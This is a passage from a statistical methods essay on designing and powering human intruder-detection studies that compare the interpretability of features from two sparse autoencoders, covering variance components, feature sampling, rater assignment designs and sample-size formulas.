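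Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, since the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.87 from 40 features runs from about 0.77 to 0.93. These 40 features may have varied much more than the assumed $\sigma_F$, but it seems likelier that both people judged the same sets of excerpts. An unusually easy or confusing set would then have moved both people's scores in the same direction. In that case the correlation measures how similarly two people respond to the same excerpts, and it overstates how well four trials measure a feature.

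A high correlation also does not rule out raters favouring one method. If one labeller did 10 points better than the other on every feature of A and no better on B, their scores could still be highly correlated across features.

### Running a pilot

A pilot can separate the sources of variation if several raters judge the same features and each rater judges every feature more than once. Suppose the team draws 10 features from each autoencoder and recruits eight raters. Every rater completes two trials on each of the 20 features, with newly drawn excerpts each time. That makes 40 trials per rater, 16 per feature and 320 in all.

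| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| the same rater's two answers on one feature | noise from the excerpts and from guessing |
| different raters on one feature | how far people disagree about what the feature shows |
| different features of one method, minus trial noise | $\sigma_F$ |
| different raters' gaps between A and B, minus trial noise | $\sigma_{RM}$ |

Fresh excerpts matter because the difficulty of shared ones would be mistaken for a property of the feature, which would inflate $\sigma_F$. Using several raters matters because, when one person does all the trials on a feature, that person's particular skill with the feature is also counted in $\sigma_F$.

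Twenty features give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If 20 scores have an observed standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.19 to 0.37. The interval is somewhat narrower for accuracy, which can't go below 0 or above 1. The required number of features is roughly proportional to the variance, so the study might need 40% fewer features than the number calculated from the pilot, or more than twice as many. A cautious plan uses an upper limit that the true standard deviation has only a 20% chance of exceeding. For 20 features, this limit is 18% above the estimate, or 0.29, and it raises the required number of features by almost 40%.

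The pilot provides much less information about $\sigma_{RM}$. If that value were 0.05, raters' true gaps between A and B would have a standard deviation of 7 points. But a gap measured on 20 trials per method has almost 13 points of trial noise. The observed gaps would have a standard deviation of 14.7 points if raters differed in this way and 12.8 if they didn't, and eight raters are far too few to tell these apart. Thirty raters with 200 trials per method each would be enough to distinguish the raters' differences clearly from trial noise, but that takes 12,000 trials, more than most teams would run in a pilot.

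A pilot or main study with only one training run per method cannot measure variation between runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar variants of an autoencoder with three seeds each and scored them on 34 automated metrics. Only seven of the metrics convincingly distinguished differences between the variants from the noise between seeds and between snapshots of the same run. The automated interpretability score was not one of them, though human scores may behave differently.

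### Why the pilot's difference is a poor planning value

The difference observed in the pilot above is too noisy to use for $\delta$. Its standard error is 12 points even if no rater leans towards a method. If the true difference is 10 points in favour of B, there is a one in five chance that the pilot will favour A.

Selection makes this worse, because teams tend to continue with a project when its pilot looks promising. If the team goes ahead only when the pilot shows an advantage of at least 10 points, the pilots that pass will show an average advantage of almost 20 points, although the true advantage is 10. A study with 80% power to detect 20 points has only about 30% power to detect 10. Brysbaert and Stevens advise against planning with published effect sizes for the same reason. Journals favour significant results, which tend to overstate the effect. The pilot's variance estimates are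 imprecise too, but the team does not use them to decide whether to continue.

### The variances that studies seldom report

Most human evaluations in interpretability report averages and measures of agreement. *Sparse Feature Circuits* gives mean ratings for features and neurons, and notes that a truly random sample of annotators would probably have varied more. *From Input to Output* gives correlations and a chance-corrected agreement score, and *C²R* gives a match rate and a correlation with a language-model judge. Neither $\sigma_F$ nor $\sigma_{RM}$ can be calculated from these figures.

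A published interval sometimes lets a team estimate part of what it needs to know about the variance. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports a 90% interval of 0 to 0.26 for the advantage, which implies a standard error of about 0.08. The raters produced 171 matched pairs of ratings, so a single paired difference has a standard deviation of about $0.08 \times \sqrt{171} \approx 1.0$ on a scale from 0 to 2. A team that repeats this design can plan with that number. But each feature received only one rating, so nobody can separate the variation due to features, raters and trial noise. A team that wants several ratings per feature needs those separate estimates.

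Reliability coefficients are rarer and easy to misread. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people made 315 evaluations of interpretability explanations. Differences between the explanations accounted for 4% to 11% of the variance in a single person's rating, depending on the criterion. The paper attributes this to raters with different expertise using the scale differently. When every rater judges both methods, general strictness cancels out of the comparison, as general skill does. The coefficient does not separate it from strictness towards one method, which does not cancel out.

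No published estimate of $\sigma_{RM}$ for sparse autoencoders seems to exist. Zimmermann and colleagues released more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 of which passed their quality checks, and these would provide estimates of $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_W$ for vision models. But each participant saw units from only one model, so the data can't be used to compare one person's results between models. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the right design, since its raters scored the same 100 features under every visualisation method, but only four of them were human. If the differences between methods for four people gave an estimate of 0.05 for $\sigma_{RM}$, the true value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.19.

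The nearest substitute comes from ratings of computer-generated text. Published papers rarely report how much raters vary, so for *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card and colleagues fitted models to several large datasets in which many people had rated the output of several systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of raters' preferences for a system was 0.04 in their low-variance setting and 0.11 in their high-variance one, and individual estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.17. Converting these figures to $\sigma_{RM}$ can raise or lower them by a factor of up to 1.4, depending on how the model codes the systems. Intruder trials have a correct answer, so they leave less room for taste than quality ratings do. But raters' vocabulary affected the intruder scores in Hoyle and colleagues' study of topic models, so assuming that $\sigma_{RM}$ is zero would be optimistic.

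### Planning over a range

Card and colleagues ran their power simulations under both settings, and the same approach works here. The illustrative study uses a central value of 0.05 for $\sigma_{RM}$, with 0 and 0.10 as alternatives. For $\sigma_F$, the central value is 0.25 and the alternatives are 0.20 and 0.30. If $R$ raters share the trials evenly and all judge both methods, their individual tendencies to favor one method add $2\sigma_{RM}^2/R$ to the variance of the observed difference. The table applies this to 100 features per method, 15 trials per feature and 10 raters.

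| Assumptions | $\sigma_F$ | $\sigma_{RM}$ | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | 0.20 | 0 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| central | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| unfavourable | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 17.7 |

The team wanted to detect a difference of 10 points, which this design can do only under the favourable assumptions. The leanings ($\sigma_{RM}$) matter more than the spread of the features ($\sigma_F$). Raising $\sigma_F$ alone from 0.25 to 0.30 increases the minimum detectable difference from 12.4 to 14.0 points, while raising $\sigma_{RM}$ alone from 0.05 to 0.10 increases it to 16.5. The team can protect itself against a large $\sigma_{RM}$ without measuring it. If 40 people share the same 3,000 trials, the minimum detectable difference falls from 16.5 points back to 12.4.

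## Choosing the features and assigning them to raters

The team has to decide which features the 3,000 trials will cover and how to divide those trials among the 40 raters. Mistakes in either decision are hard to correct in the analysis.

### Which features to draw

The simplest method is to draw 100 features at random from each autoencoder. But some features are dead, which means they almost never activate. *Jumping Ahead* counts a feature as dead if it is active on fewer than one in ten million tokens. Raters can't judge a feature without examples, so studies leave dead features out, and Kissane and colleagues drew only from live ones. The results then describe only live features, and an autoencoder may have few of them. Suppose two autoencoders have 16,000 features each. A has 15,000 live features with a mean accuracy of 0.65, and B has 9,000 with a mean of 0.70. If raters score 0.90 on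 readable features and 0.20 on the rest, B has the higher mean but only about 6,400 readable features, against 9,600 for A. Studies should therefore report the number of live features along with the mean.

Live features can also activate too rarely to test. Fifteen intruder trials with four new genuine excerpts each require 60 excerpts that activate the feature. A team that drops features with fewer excerpts should apply the same cut-off to both methods and report how many features it dropped from each.

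Any further screening of features can change their average score a lot. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* used features from a band of fairly low activation frequencies, which the researchers chose after an earlier sampling design had found nothing. Of these features, 12% reached an accuracy of 0.5, compared with 53% of the 17 that recurred most reliably across training seeds. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, crowdworkers gave random autoencoder features an average of 52.8 out of 100 and random neurons an average of 32.6. Features that the researchers had picked out as part of a circuit averaged 62.3 in one set and 81.5 in another. Selecting features from a circuit therefore raised the average by up to 29 points, more than the 20-point difference between random features and random neurons.

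Stratified sampling divides the features into groups and draws a set number from each. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used language models as judges to compare 25 features from each of three autoencoders, spread over the four quarters of the range of activation frequencies. If a team forms these quarters separately within each autoencoder, the plain average still describes the whole set of live features. If it applies the same frequency limits to both autoencoders and draws equally from each group, it compares features that activate about equally often, but no longer penalises a method for producing many rare, incoherent features.

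Zimmermann and colleagues first drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, because later layers usually have more units. This makes a unit in a layer of 64 units 16 times as likely to be picked as one in a layer of 1,024. The average over the sampled units therefore describes a typical layer rather than a typical unit, unless the analyst gives units from large layers more weight.

A random draw from the feature list also tends to miss the features that users see most often. In *Jumping Ahead*, fewer than 0.06% of features were active on more than 10% of tokens. With 16,000 features, that would be at most ten, and a sample of 100 would usually include none of them. Yet ten such features would average at least one activation per token between them, so anyone reading through a text would see them repeatedly. To sample the features users see, a team could draw random tokens and then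 pick from the features active on them.

Accuracy also varies with how strongly the examples activate the feature, by up to 20 points in Paulo and Belrose's data, so both methods need the same mix of strong and weak examples. With ten trials per feature, the team can get this mix by taking one example from each tenth of the activation range.

### Three ways to assign features to raters

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) classifies experiments by whether participants, the items they respond to and the experimental conditions are crossed or nested. When the conditions are methods that extract features, each feature belongs to one method, so features are always nested within conditions. Only comparisons of ways to display features, such as the one in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, can cross features with conditions.

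Three main designs remain for methods that extract features. In the grids below, four raters judge four features from each method, and each number is a count of trials. Each design uses 32 trials, eight per rater and four per feature.

Every rater sees all features of both methods:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
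| Rater 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every rater sees a share of the features of both methods:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 2 | | | 2 | 2 | | |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 2 | | | 2 | 2 | | |
| Rater 3 | | | 2 | 2 | | | 2 | 2 |
| Rater 4 | | | 2 | 2 | | | 2 | 2 |

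Each method has its own raters:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | | | | |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | | | | |
| Rater 3 | | | | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater 4 | | | | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The designs differ in which sources of error remain in the difference between the method means.

| Source of error | All features | A share of both | Separate raters |
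|---|---|---|---|
| differences between features | remains | remains | remains |
| raters' general skill or leniency | cancels | cancels | remains |
| raters' leanings towards one method | remains | remains | remains |
| noise in single trials | remains | remains | remains |

Differences in raters' general skill cancel out only if each rater does the same number of trials for both methods. Suppose two raters share the work and one is 20 percentage points more accurate than the other. If the better rater does 60% of the trials for method A and 40% of those for method B, the extra accuracy adds 12 points to A's average and 8 to B's, so A appears 4 points better for reasons unrelated to its features.

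When each method has its own raters, differences in rater skill don't cancel. If we assume that raters' general accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, five raters per method would add an error with a standard deviation of 6.3 points to the difference between methods. Zimmermann and colleagues used at least 63 people for each model. With 63 raters per method, the standard deviation of the error would be 1.8 points, which makes separate raters much less of a problem. Judd and colleagues point out that when people see both conditions, the first may affect their responses to the second, or they may guess the purpose of the study. I wouldn't expect either effect to be large in a blinded intruder test on mixed features, so separate raters mainly make sense when the methods need different instructions.

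The choice between the first two designs depends on how many responses one person can give. Judd and colleagues show that giving each participant different items always yields more power than giving everyone the same ones, as long as each participant gives the same number of responses. If 30 participants respond to 15 items each, a fully crossed design covers 15 items and a fully nested one covers 450. If 450 suitable items are hard to find, a compromise is to split the participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, which covers 45.

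Some studies have used very few features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had 16 people describe and predict the activations of two features of a vision model, one for branches and one for water. The study was meant to validate an automated score, but comparing methods would require far more features.

The second design suits the illustrative study well. The team draws 100 features from each autoencoder and splits them into five blocks, each with 20 features from A and 20 from B. Each block has its own 15 raters, who each do one trial on every feature in it, so every feature still gets 15 trials. In total, 75 raters complete 40 trials each, or 3,000 trials. With the central assumptions, the minimum detectable difference is 11.0 points, compared with 12.4 when ten raters share the same trials. Different people rate the features in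 different blocks, so a ranking of single features would partly reflect who rated them. The comparison of methods doesn't have this problem because each block contains equal numbers of features from both.

### What pairing can still achieve

Features can't be crossed with methods, but a team can balance the other factors across methods. *Jumping Ahead* used autoencoders of three types at three layers, three sites (places within a layer) and three sparsity levels, with about 20, 75 or 150 features active at a time. Each rater judged one feature from every autoencoder, so each rating of one type can be matched with a rating of each other type that has the same layer, site, rater and approximate sparsity. The earlier Gated autoencoder study paired ratings by model, layer, site and rater.

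Pairing adds more precision when the paired characteristic explains more of the variation. Kissane and colleagues' results give a rough estimate for layers. Across the 12 layers of the language model GPT-2 Small, the share of interpretable features had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Samples of 30 features would produce about 7 points of scatter by chance, which leaves roughly 10 points of real variation between layers. This is a variance of 0.011, compared with 0.159 for a single yes-or-no verdict. Comparing the methods within layers would therefore remove about 7% of the variance, which would improve precision about as much as rating 7% more features.

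Pairing is more valuable as protection against bias. The share of interpretable features was 97% in layer 4 and 60% in layer 8. If all of A's features came from layer 4 and all of B's from layer 8, A would seem 37 percentage points better even if the methods were equally good. The methods should also be matched on sparsity, since a developer can usually make either one sparser. The conclusion then applies only to methods at equal sparsity, which is usually the comparison a developer wants.

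### Evidence from summarisation studies

Researchers who compare programs for summarising text face a similar problem. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how study design affects the results. They first surveyed 95 human evaluations from 58 papers and found that only 26 of the evaluations had a fully described design. Without that description, a report of 100 summaries with three ratings each could mean that three people rated everything or that 300 people took part.

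For their own data, they divided 100 documents into 20 blocks of five. Each document had five summaries, four by programs and one reference summary. Three annotators judged all the summaries in each block, and nobody judged more than one block. Each of the two tasks, one on coherence and one on repetition, took 60 annotators and 1,500 judgements.

Steen and Markert then fitted a statistical model to the ratings, set the differences between the systems to zero and simulated new studies with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. Standard tests that ignore who gave which rating should find a difference in only 5% of such studies, but they found one in about 40% when there were only three annotators in total. With 60 annotators, the error rate was still about 3 percentage points too high. This is the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy again, except that the tests ignore differences between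 annotators rather than between words.

In further simulations, Steen and Markert analysed the ratings correctly and compared designs with the same number of judgements. Power fell sharply when only a few annotators took part. It was always higher when each annotator judged different documents than when several annotators judged the same ones. They therefore see no advantage in collecting several judgements per summary when the aim is to compare systems.

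This advice probably applies even more strongly to features. Every system summarises the same documents, so a document's general difficulty cancels out when the systems are compared. Differences in difficulty between features don't cancel out, so adding features also reduces a source of error that the summarisation comparisons don't have. Several trials per feature are still useful if the team also wants scores for single features, or if recruiting and training raters for very small tasks costs too much.

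### Running the trials

Raters should not know which method a feature comes from, especially if they helped develop one of the methods. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, the judges saw neutral labels (F01 to F75), and the display left out the architecture and the activation frequency. Frequency can reveal the method if one autoencoder has many more frequently active features than the other. In the Gated autoencoder study, a debugging problem weakened the blinding, because some raters rated certain features separately and so knew which site those features came from.

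The two methods should appear in random order within each person's session. If a rater did all the trials for A first, practice would favour B and fatigue would favour A. A rater who has worked out a feature on the first trial will also find a second trial of it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues never showed a person the same unit twice, and the five-block design above follows the same rule. A pilot that needs repeated trials can mix the features, as Paulo and Belrose did.

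Zimmermann and colleagues gave each online worker at least five practice trials, 40 real trials and five obvious catch trials. They thought that workers might get bored and answer randomly in tasks of 100 trials or more. They excluded people who failed more than one catch trial, finished in under 135 seconds or chose the same screen position in over 90% of trials. These exclusions, other checks and the removal of repeat participants removed 43% of the responses. At that rate, researchers who need 75 usable raters would have to recruit about 130.

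The team should fix its rules for excluding raters in advance. The rules should not exclude people for low accuracy on the real trials, because incoherent features produce low accuracy even in careful raters. If each method has its own raters, the method with worse features might also frustrate more of them into answering carelessly. Excluding those people would leave that method with its most patient raters and could inflate its score.

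Fresh examples for each trial matter in the main study as much as in the pilot. Assume that a third of the trial variance of 0.165 comes from the particular set of excerpts and the rest from raters and guessing. If 15 raters all see the same set, the noise variance in the feature's score is

$$0.055 + \frac{0.110}{15} \approx 0.062$$

which is as large as the variance between features. With a new set for every trial, it is $0.165/15 = 0.011$. Zimmermann and colleagues took a middle course and collected three responses to each of several trials per unit. They also sorted the candidate reference images into nine bands by activation and took one from each band for every trial, so that no trial had systematically stronger references than another.

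Before recruiting raters, the team can test whether a simple rule solves the trials. In the Boltz-1 study, a rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found the intruder in 36% of trials, compared with 34% for the language-model judge. A similar rule would work on text if the intruder's highlighted word differed from the one shared by the other four examples. Such trials favor features that always activate on the same word, so a method whose features depend on context would score worse even if people could understand them. Choosing intruders with the same highlighted word as the other examples would make raters rely on context.

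## Calculating how many features, raters and trials are needed

With 3,000 trials, the five-block design can detect a difference of 11.0 points, slightly larger than the team's target of 10. The team could reach the target without adding trials. If the same 75 raters spread their 3,000 trials over 500 features per method instead of 100, the design would detect a difference of 6.5 points. This is because the variance of the observed difference has three parts, which depend on different design decisions.

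### The variance of the observed difference

Suppose the team draws $F$ features from each method and $R$ raters share the trials evenly, so that everyone judges both methods and every feature gets $T$ trials. The observed mean for method A then misses its true mean for three reasons. The $F$ features in the sample may be better or worse than A's features in general, which contributes a variance of $\sigma_F^2/F$. Each rater leans a little towards or away from A, and averaging these leanings over $R$ people leaves $\sigma_{RM}^2/R$. The $F \times T$ single answers are noisy, which adds $\sigma_W^2/(FT)$. The same three errors affect B. If they are independent of the errors for A, the variances add up, and the observed difference $D$ has the variance

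$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \frac{2\sigma_F^2}{F} + \frac{2\sigma_{RM}^2}{R} + \frac{2\sigma_W^2}{F \cdot T}$$

Raters' general skill cancels in this design, so it needs no term. In the five-block design, with the central assumptions from the pilot and the literature, the three variance terms are 0.00125 for features, 0.00007 for raters and 0.00022 for trial noise. Features account for 81% of the variance, so a team that wants more precision should start by adding features.

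With ten raters, 100 features and 15 trials per feature, the smallest detectable difference is 12.4 points. Doubling the trials per feature adds 3,000 trials but lowers this only to 12.1 points. With the original number of trials, doubling the raters lowers it to 11.6 points, and doubling the features lowers it to 10.3.

The formula assumes that each trial on a feature uses new examples and a different rater. Otherwise the noise falls more slowly than $1/T$. If the methods have different numbers of features, $1/F_A + 1/F_B$ replaces $2/F$. A study with 50 features from A and 150 from B is therefore only as precise as one with 75 from each.

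Judd and colleagues give the same formula in different notation, for designs in which participants see both conditions but each item belongs to only one. They code the conditions as +1 and −1, which makes their variance for raters' leanings half of $\sigma_{RM}^2$, and they count the items in both conditions together. To use their formula for the illustrative study, the team has to enter 0.00125 instead of 0.0025 for the leanings, and 200 items instead of 100.

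Miller's formula for language-model benchmarks has the same form but no term for raters. It also subtracts a term for questions that are easy or hard for both models, which has no counterpart here because the two methods share no features.

### From a difference to a number of features

A design has 80% power at the 5% level when the true difference is 2.80 standard errors. The variance of the observed difference can therefore be at most

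$$\mathrm{Var}(D) \le \left(\frac{\delta}{2.80}\right)^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{7.85}$$

For 10 points this limit is 0.00127, and all three terms together have to stay below it. If raters have no leanings, solving for $F$ gives

$$F = \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}\left(\sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{T}\right)$$

The table applies this to the illustrative study.

| Trials per feature | Features per method for 10 points | Trials per method for 10 points | Features per method for 5 points |
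|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 357 | 357 | 1,428 |
| 3 | 184 | 553 | 738 |
| 5 | 150 | 750 | 600 |
| 10 | 124 | 1,240 | 496 |
| unlimited | 98 | unlimited | 392 |

Using ten trials per feature instead of one saves 233 features per method but requires more than three times as many trials in total. No number of trials brings the requirement below 98 features, because with 98 the error from sampling features alone reaches the limit. Detecting a 5-point difference requires four times as many features in every row, and at least 392.

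Another advantage of using one trial per feature in a right-or-wrong test is that the number of features needed doesn't depend on $\sigma_F$. The variance of a single answer is $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean accuracy, regardless of how much of it comes from differences between features. The 357 features are therefore enough whether $\sigma_F$ is 0.20 or 0.30. With ten trials per feature, the requirement would range from 92 features to 163. A team without a good estimate of $\sigma_F$ can therefore use one trial per feature. It still needs a rough estimate of the mean accuracy, but even in the worst case, a mean of 50%, about 390 features would be enough.

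Stricter goals raise these numbers by a fixed factor. A team that wants 90% power instead of 80% needs 34% more features. Comparing three methods in pairs takes three tests, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which for three tests raises the required number of features by about a third. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) tested each effect on 11 codes, so the researchers also calculated power at the corrected level of 0.05/11.

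### The ceiling on power

When every rater judges every feature once, $T$ equals $R$, and recruiting more raters reduces both the raters' term and the noise term towards zero. The features' term stays at $2\sigma_F^2/F$, so with a fixed number of features, power approaches a ceiling that may be far below 100%. Westfall, Kenny and Judd proved this for crossed designs in 2014, and Judd and colleagues extended the analysis to nested designs.

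For a true difference $\delta$, the ceiling is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma_F^2/F}} - 1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. With $\sigma_F = 0.25$, the ceilings are as follows.

| Features per method | Highest possible power for 10 points | Highest possible power for 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 10% |
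| 50 | 52% | 17% |
| 100 | 81% | 29% |
| 200 | 98% | 52% |
| 400 | over 99% | 81% |

Researchers may not notice that their study already has almost as much power as adding raters can give it. With 20 features per method and 40 raters who each judge every feature, the power to detect a 10-point difference is 23%. An unlimited number of raters would add only one percentage point.

A study with too few items can lack power however many participants it has, although Judd and colleagues note that many researchers expect enough participants to guarantee adequate power. They plotted power for a medium effect of $d = 0.5$ with up to 4,096 participants and either eight or 32 items in total. According to their formula, if the items account for 30% of the variance, power cannot exceed about 20% with eight items or about 70% with 32. They also cite a meta-analysis of research on judging deception, in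 which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

A more uniform set of features raises the maximum achievable power. If the team compared only features within a narrow band of activation frequencies and this lowered $\sigma_F$ to 0.20, the minimum number of features needed to detect a 10-point difference would fall from 98 to 63. However, the conclusion would apply only to features in that band. Judd and colleagues give the same warning about studies of face perception, where researchers often edit out facial hair and other idiosyncrasies.

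Claims about a method also require more than one training run per method. If averages differ between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, as assumed earlier, using one run per method adds $2 \times 0.03^2 = 0.0018$ to the variance. That exceeds the limit of 0.00127, so the study could not reach 80% power to detect a 10-point difference even if thousands of people rated every feature. Five runs per method would reduce the added variance to 0.00036.

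### How many trials each feature should get

The noise term depends only on the total number of trials, $F \times T$, so dividing a fixed total differently doesn't change it. Spreading the trials over more features reduces the features' term and leaves the other two unchanged. The next table shows this for 75 raters and 3,000 total trials, with $\sigma_{RM} = 0.05$.

| Features per method | Trials per feature | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
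|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 15 | 11.0 |
| 300 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 500 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 5.4 |

If trials were the only cost, one per feature would always be best. But features can cost money too. A researcher may need to check that a simple rule doesn't give away the intruder, or the team may have to run a lot of text through the model to find enough examples of a rare feature. Let $c_F$ be the cost of preparing a feature and $c_T$ the cost of a trial. The cost per method is $F(c_F + c_T T)$. Since the required $F$ is proportional to $\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_W^2/T$, the team should choose the $T$ that minimises

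$$(c_F + c_T T)\left(\sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{T}\right)$$

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on $T$: $c_T\sigma_F^2 T$, which grows with each additional trial, and $c_F\sigma_W^2/T$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{c_F}{c_T} \times \frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_F^2}}$$

In the illustrative study, $\sigma_W^2/\sigma_F^2$ is 2.64. If a researcher spends five minutes preparing each feature and a rater spends 30 seconds on each trial at the same hourly cost, the cost ratio is 10 and the best $T$ is about 5. With a ratio of 50, the best $T$ is 11 or 12. If software prepares everything and a feature costs less than about 0.4 times as much as a trial, the formula gives a value below 1, and the team should run one trial per feature.

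The number of trials per feature does not have to be exact. With a cost ratio of 10 and five trials per feature, 80% power to detect a 10-point difference costs the equivalent of 2,249 trials per method. Three trials per feature would cost 7% more, and ten would cost 10% more. The increase is larger at the extremes, at 75% for one trial per feature and 28% for 15.

Miller advises running a language model on each benchmark question often enough to make the noise term much smaller than the variance between questions. In one of his examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. This works well when the set of questions is fixed and extra answers cost little. It is less well suited to human ratings of autoencoder features, because there are thousands more features to sample and each extra human answer costs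 as much as the last.

*Power, Dominance, and Constraint* addresses the same question for psychology experiments, where researchers can add participants or give each participant more trials. It finds that adding participants increases power the most. In a comparison of interpretability methods, features correspond to participants because they are the sampled units that each receive several trials.

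However, simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) suggest that using as many as 100 raters per item could make a study more sensitive. The paper also finds that the best balance between items and ratings per item depends on the metric. If the metric is the number of items on which one model beats the other, adding items is more likely to help than adding ratings.

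The number of trials needed per feature depends on the metric, because noise cancels out in some calculations and not in others. When a team averages accuracy over features, lucky answers on one feature offset unlucky answers on another. Mean absolute error counts every error as positive, so noise accumulates. Counting the features that pass a cut-off has a similar problem. If a team calls a feature interpretable when raters solve at least 80% of its trials, a feature with a true score of 0.65 would pass 43% of the time with five trials and 12% of the time with 20. A team that wants to report the share of interpretable features therefore needs many trials per feature, while a comparison of mean accuracies can manage with few.

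### The minimum number of raters

Raters' leanings also set a limit, because additional features don't reduce the term $2\sigma_{RM}^2/R$. If this term alone exceeds $\delta^2/7.85$, the study cannot reach 80% power. The number of raters therefore has to exceed

$$R_{\min} = 15.7 \times \frac{\sigma_{RM}^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma_{RM} = 0.05$, the minimum number of raters is 3.9 for a 10-point difference and 15.7 for a 5-point difference. Three raters could not reach 80% power for 10 points even if they judged every feature in both autoencoders, and a 5-point difference requires at least 16 raters. If $\sigma_{RM}$ is 0.10, the minimum rises to 16 raters for 10 points and 63 for 5.

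A panel with the minimum number of raters is impractical because it leaves almost none of the limit for the other two terms. The table gives the number of features needed per method, with three trials each and $\sigma_{RM} = 0.05$.

| Raters | Features for 10 points | Trials per rater | Features for 5 points | Trials per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,764 | 14,646 | impossible | |
| 5 | 858 | 1,029 | impossible | |
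| 10 | 304 | 182 | impossible | |
| 20 | 230 | 69 | 3,430 | 1,029 |
| 40 | 205 | 31 | 1,215 | 182 |
| 100 | 192 | 12 | 876 | 53 |

Adding a fifth rater reduces the number of features needed from nearly 10,000 to fewer than 900. Beyond 40 raters, adding more hardly reduces the number of features needed for a 10-point difference, and each new rater has to read the instructions and practise. If this adds the equivalent of ten trials per person, about as many as Zimmermann and colleagues used for practice and catch trials, the total work needed to detect a 10-point difference is lowest with 20 to 40 raters.

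A better plan for the illustrative study uses more features than the earlier plan of 100 features with 15 trials each, and fewer trials on each feature. The team divides 42 raters into 14 groups of three. Each group gets its own 25 features from A and 25 from B, and each rater does one trial per feature. This gives 350 features per method and 50 trials per rater, or 2,100 trials in total. The design can detect a difference of 7.9 points under the central assumptions and 9.9 points under the unfavourable ones, with $\sigma_F = 0.30$ and $\sigma_{RM} = 0.10$. The earlier plan needed 900 more trials and missed the 10-point target even under the central assumptions. To have 42 raters left after exclusions at the rate in Zimmermann and colleagues' study, the team would recruit about 74 people.

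*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) provides evidence that ignoring raters' habits makes a study look stronger than it is. In its simulations, models that follow the same raters across items gave higher p-values and larger required budgets than a model that draws new raters for each item. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset, for a metric based on mean absolute error, and from 9 to 20 in a dataset on toxic language.

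The paper also found that giving each batch of items its own raters increases the overall variance, because each batch's scores reflect the habits of its raters. In the new plan, as in the five-block design, this extra variance affects the scores of single features but not the comparison of methods.

### Why small panels have less power than the formula predicts

A small panel of raters causes the same problem as a small number of training runs. Five people are too few to estimate well how much raters' leanings differ, so the test needs a multiplier larger than 1.96, which lowers its power.

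Judd and colleagues calculate power with the noncentral t distribution, which describes the observed difference divided by its estimated standard error when the true difference is not zero. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information was used to estimate the standard error. Judd and colleagues calculate the degrees of freedom with Satterthwaite's approximation, which combines the random factors and gives the most weight to those that contribute most to the variance.

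The effect is roughly as follows for designs with three trials per feature and a 10-point difference, all of which would have 80% power under the normal approximation.

| Raters | Features per method | Degrees of freedom | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 858 | 5 | about 60% |
| 10 | 304 | 19 | about 76% |
| 20 | 230 | 54 | about 79% |

The correction also raises the minimum number of raters by about two. A 10-point difference requires six or seven raters instead of four, and a 5-point difference requires about 18 instead of 16. With 20 or more raters, the approximation is good enough for planning.

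Brysbaert and Stevens found a larger gap when they tested the 2014 formulas of Westfall, Kenny and Judd on reaction times from their word-recognition dataset. For 40 participants, the formulas required 83 words, or about 96 after allowing for lost data. Brysbaert and Stevens then simulated studies by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of participants and words from the dataset. With 40 participants, power was only 70% with 100 words and 74% with 120.

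They suspect that the formulas were too optimistic because the size of the effect varied very little between people and between words compared with the noise in single reaction times, which makes estimates of that variation unstable. Features differ much more relative to trial noise, so the estimate of $\sigma_F$ should be more stable. The estimate of $\sigma_{RM}$ is unstable for the same reason as theirs, which is another reason to plan for a range of values.

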